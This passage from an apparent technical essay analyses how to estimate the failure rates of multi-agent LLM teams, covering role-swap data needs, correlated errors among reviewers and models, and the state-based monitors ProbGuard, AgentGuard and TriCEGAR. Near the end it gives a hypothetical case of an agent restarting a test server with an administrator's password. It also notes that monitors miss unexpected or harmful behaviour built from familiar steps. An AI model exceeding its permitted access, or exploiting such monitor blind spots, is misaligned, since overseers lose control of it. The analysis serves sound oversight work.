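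Hoeffding's bound shows how much data each assignment would need. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs under the same conditions. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs. The team of five has 120 possible assignments, so if they share no data, the total is about 2.2 million. Even then, each estimate separately has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. To be 95% sure that all 120 are right at once, the designer needs about 5.1 million. A new version of the language model could make all of these runs out of date.

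These numbers are somewhat too pessimistic for rare failures. If a team completes 299 runs without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Testing all 120 assignments this way takes 35,880 runs. But a team that fails in 0.5% of runs, well within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

Ordinary operation won't supply the missing data either, because most runs use the usual role assignment, and unusual assignments mostly occur after something has gone wrong. The designer has to create those unusual assignments deliberately and test them.

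### Getting by with less data

One reply is to reuse whatever the change leaves alone. Instead of measuring each assignment, the designer can measure each agent in each role. Five agents and four roles make 20 combinations, and a single run provides data on four of them. Five assignments, in which the roles rotate around the agents, cover all 20. At 18,445 runs each, that is 92,225 runs in total, or 24 times fewer than before. (This gives the accuracy for each agent's part, and errors in the parts can grow when the chain combines them.)

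The saving depends on each agent doing its role equally well no matter which agents hold the other roles, which often won't be true. C's pass rate depends on which agent writes the patches, and C may miss more faults when the coder runs on the same model as C. Some evidence suggests that the broad structure of a run stays the same when the model changes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found that one state machine could reproduce the recorded behaviour of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and concluded that the tools, tasks and prompts shaped the structure more than the model did. However, two testers can follow the same steps and still pass very different shares of faulty patches.

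The designer can also work out which changes justify new measurements. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an approximation that multiplies three numbers: how often a run visits the changed state, how much a step's probability changes, and the chance of the outcome after that step. If a new coder rewrites 80% of failed patches instead of 90%, and a patch fails 0.41 times on average, the chance of a faulty merge falls by about 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.019, or 0.08 percentage points, which is too little to justify thousands of new runs. The approximation works only for small changes, and the designer still needs a rough estimate of the change's size.

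Another approach is to use an interval Markov chain, which gives each step a lowest and highest probability, and have the checker find the worst case. Suppose every agent that might become tester passes 60% to 90% of patches, 1% to 5% of the passed patches are faulty, and coders rewrite 80% to 95% of the failed ones. The chance of a faulty merge is then between 0.9% and 5.0%. These bounds hold however many times agents swap roles, as long as the ranges are right.

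But ranges estimated from few observations are wide. With 30 observations, Hoeffding's bound gives an error of plus or minus 25 percentage points. If the measured fault rate is 2%, the true rate could be as high as 27%, and the worst case for the team also rises to 27%. For an agent that nobody has tested, the range is 0 to 100%. Ranges are therefore most useful as an entry requirement, where the orchestration layer gives the tester role only to agents whose measured rates fall inside them. This requirement excludes most helpers whose prompts another agent has just written.

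Designers can also prepare the calculation in advance. Radu Calinescu, Carlo Ghezzi, Antonio Filieri and colleagues developed methods of this kind for self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration while it runs. The checker leaves the probabilities as letters and derives a formula before the system starts. Let a be the share of patches that pass, b the share of those that are faulty and r the share of failures that the coder rewrites. The chance of a faulty merge is then

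ab / (1 − (1 − a)r)

All 120 assignments have the same roles, so they can use the same formula. After a swap, the orchestration layer only has to put the new values into it, which takes almost no time. If a second tester joins, the chain has new states and needs a new formula, but a designer who allows only a few kinds of change can derive a formula for each kind.

This saves computing time, but ProbGuard's checks already take only milliseconds. The main problem is that the formula still needs E's values for a and b, which nobody has when E first joins. A formula with measured ranges seems good enough to be useful for swaps among agents with a long record, but none of these methods can replace the missing runs for a new kind of helper.

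### Failures that agents share

Multiplying the error rates of a team's members gives the chance that they all fail at once only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a patch needs approval from three testers, each of which misses 10% of faulty patches. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same faulty patch 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that all three approve 5% of faulty patches because they read the same outdated specification, and that each independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each tester still misses 10% overall, but all three now miss 5.0% of faulty patches, which is 50 times as many.

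Multiplying the agents' success rates can also give too pessimistic an estimate. If a job needs four agents that each succeed 90% of the time, independence gives a 66% chance that all succeed. If a shared cause makes all four fail together in 5% of cases, and the rest of each agent's 10% failure rate is independent, the chance rises to 77%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves more generally that, for repeated trials that share a hidden condition, assuming independence never overestimates the chance that every trial succeeds and never underestimates the chance that at least one does. The assumption can therefore make a team that relies on backups look more reliable than it is.

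He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting how many separate faults it would take to produce enough wrong approvals to meet the voting threshold. If three of five reviewers must approve and one outdated data source reaches three of them, the count is one. They prove that adding reviewers can't raise this count while the threshold stays at three. Using three different models doesn't help if all three read the same bad data. The designer has to give reviewers separate evidence or change the voting rule. Their evidence consists of mathematical proofs and simulations, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur. Takeovers probably make them more common, because a successor that inherits its predecessor's notes also inherits the mistakes in them.

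Copies of one model tend to fail together, as Anthropic's experiments showed, and different models do so to a lesser extent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, agree more often on wrong answers. Choosing the best available model for each role may therefore make the team less diverse.

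Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

Shared errors are easy to miss in testing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied language models' rough numerical estimates. When agents running the same model answered the same question, their deviations from the average answer were almost unrelated. But across many questions, different models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. A designer who tests a team by repeating one task thousands of times could therefore wrongly conclude that its members fail independently.

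Many workflows make the same assumption. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that systems often split a job into a graph of subtasks and treat each answer as reliable and independent of the others, given the answers it builds on. This can fail if, for example, A gives B and a second coder the same plan, but the plan doesn't say which unit to use for prices. B might store them in pounds while the other coder uses pence. Both would have followed the plan, but to make their work fit together, each needed to know what the other had done.

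SeqCV, a method from Yao and colleagues, runs the subtasks one at a time and gives each one all the verified answers so far. It checks the text every few words and keeps a passage only if several different models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the passage and splits the subtask into smaller ones. This raised accuracy by up to 30% over existing systems. Yao and colleagues also report that SeqCV got more useful work done than parallel systems because it didn't keep correcting the same misunderstanding.

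SeqCV should catch the mismatch between pounds and pence, since the second coder would have B's answer. It is less reliable against errors that the checking models share, because they will pass any passage they all wrongly believe. It improves answers but does not estimate how often the team will fail, so a designer who wants a probability still has to measure the whole team.

### Behaviour that has no state

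AgentGuard and ProbGuard both need someone to choose the states in advance. If an agent does something nobody expected, the model usually places the new behaviour in whichever existing state fits, without reporting an error. Suppose C again restarts the test server with an administrator's password. The patch is still in the "written" state, so the estimated chance of a faulty merge is still 1.9%.

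A role swap can cause the same problem even when every agent behaves normally. If B becomes the tester and tests its own patch, the chain above is in the same state as when C tests that patch. The designer can fix this by adding the patch's author to the state, but has to think of the problem first.

Programs can also learn the states from recorded runs. In *TriCEGAR*, the successor to AgentGuard, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) build a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent is likely to use next. They tested it on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. They haven't yet built the step that would refine the states to reduce these false alarms. The tree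 can also use only the variables that a developer chose to record, so if the log omits a patch's author, recording more runs won't let the tree take the author into account.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a language model to sort raw commands and their results into categories. A learning algorithm then infers the states, including ones that depend on earlier steps. This could reveal a distinction the designer missed, provided that distinction affected the recorded runs.

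No method can learn the probability of a step from records in which it never occurred. TriCEGAR gives such a step a probability of zero, so the step stands out as an anomaly if it happens, but the risk estimate made beforehand omits it. ProbGuard's imaginary observation gives the step a small positive probability, but that number results from the choice to add one observation and is weak evidence about the agent.

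It is therefore sensible to include a state called "unknown". The orchestration layer would move the team there after any unlisted tool call or step, and pause the run until a person has looked at it. If 1,000 runs never reach that state, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of reaching it is below 0.3% per run, provided later runs have the same conditions, which a new role assignment may change. A run also never reaches "unknown" if an agent does something harmful using only familiar steps in a familiar order.
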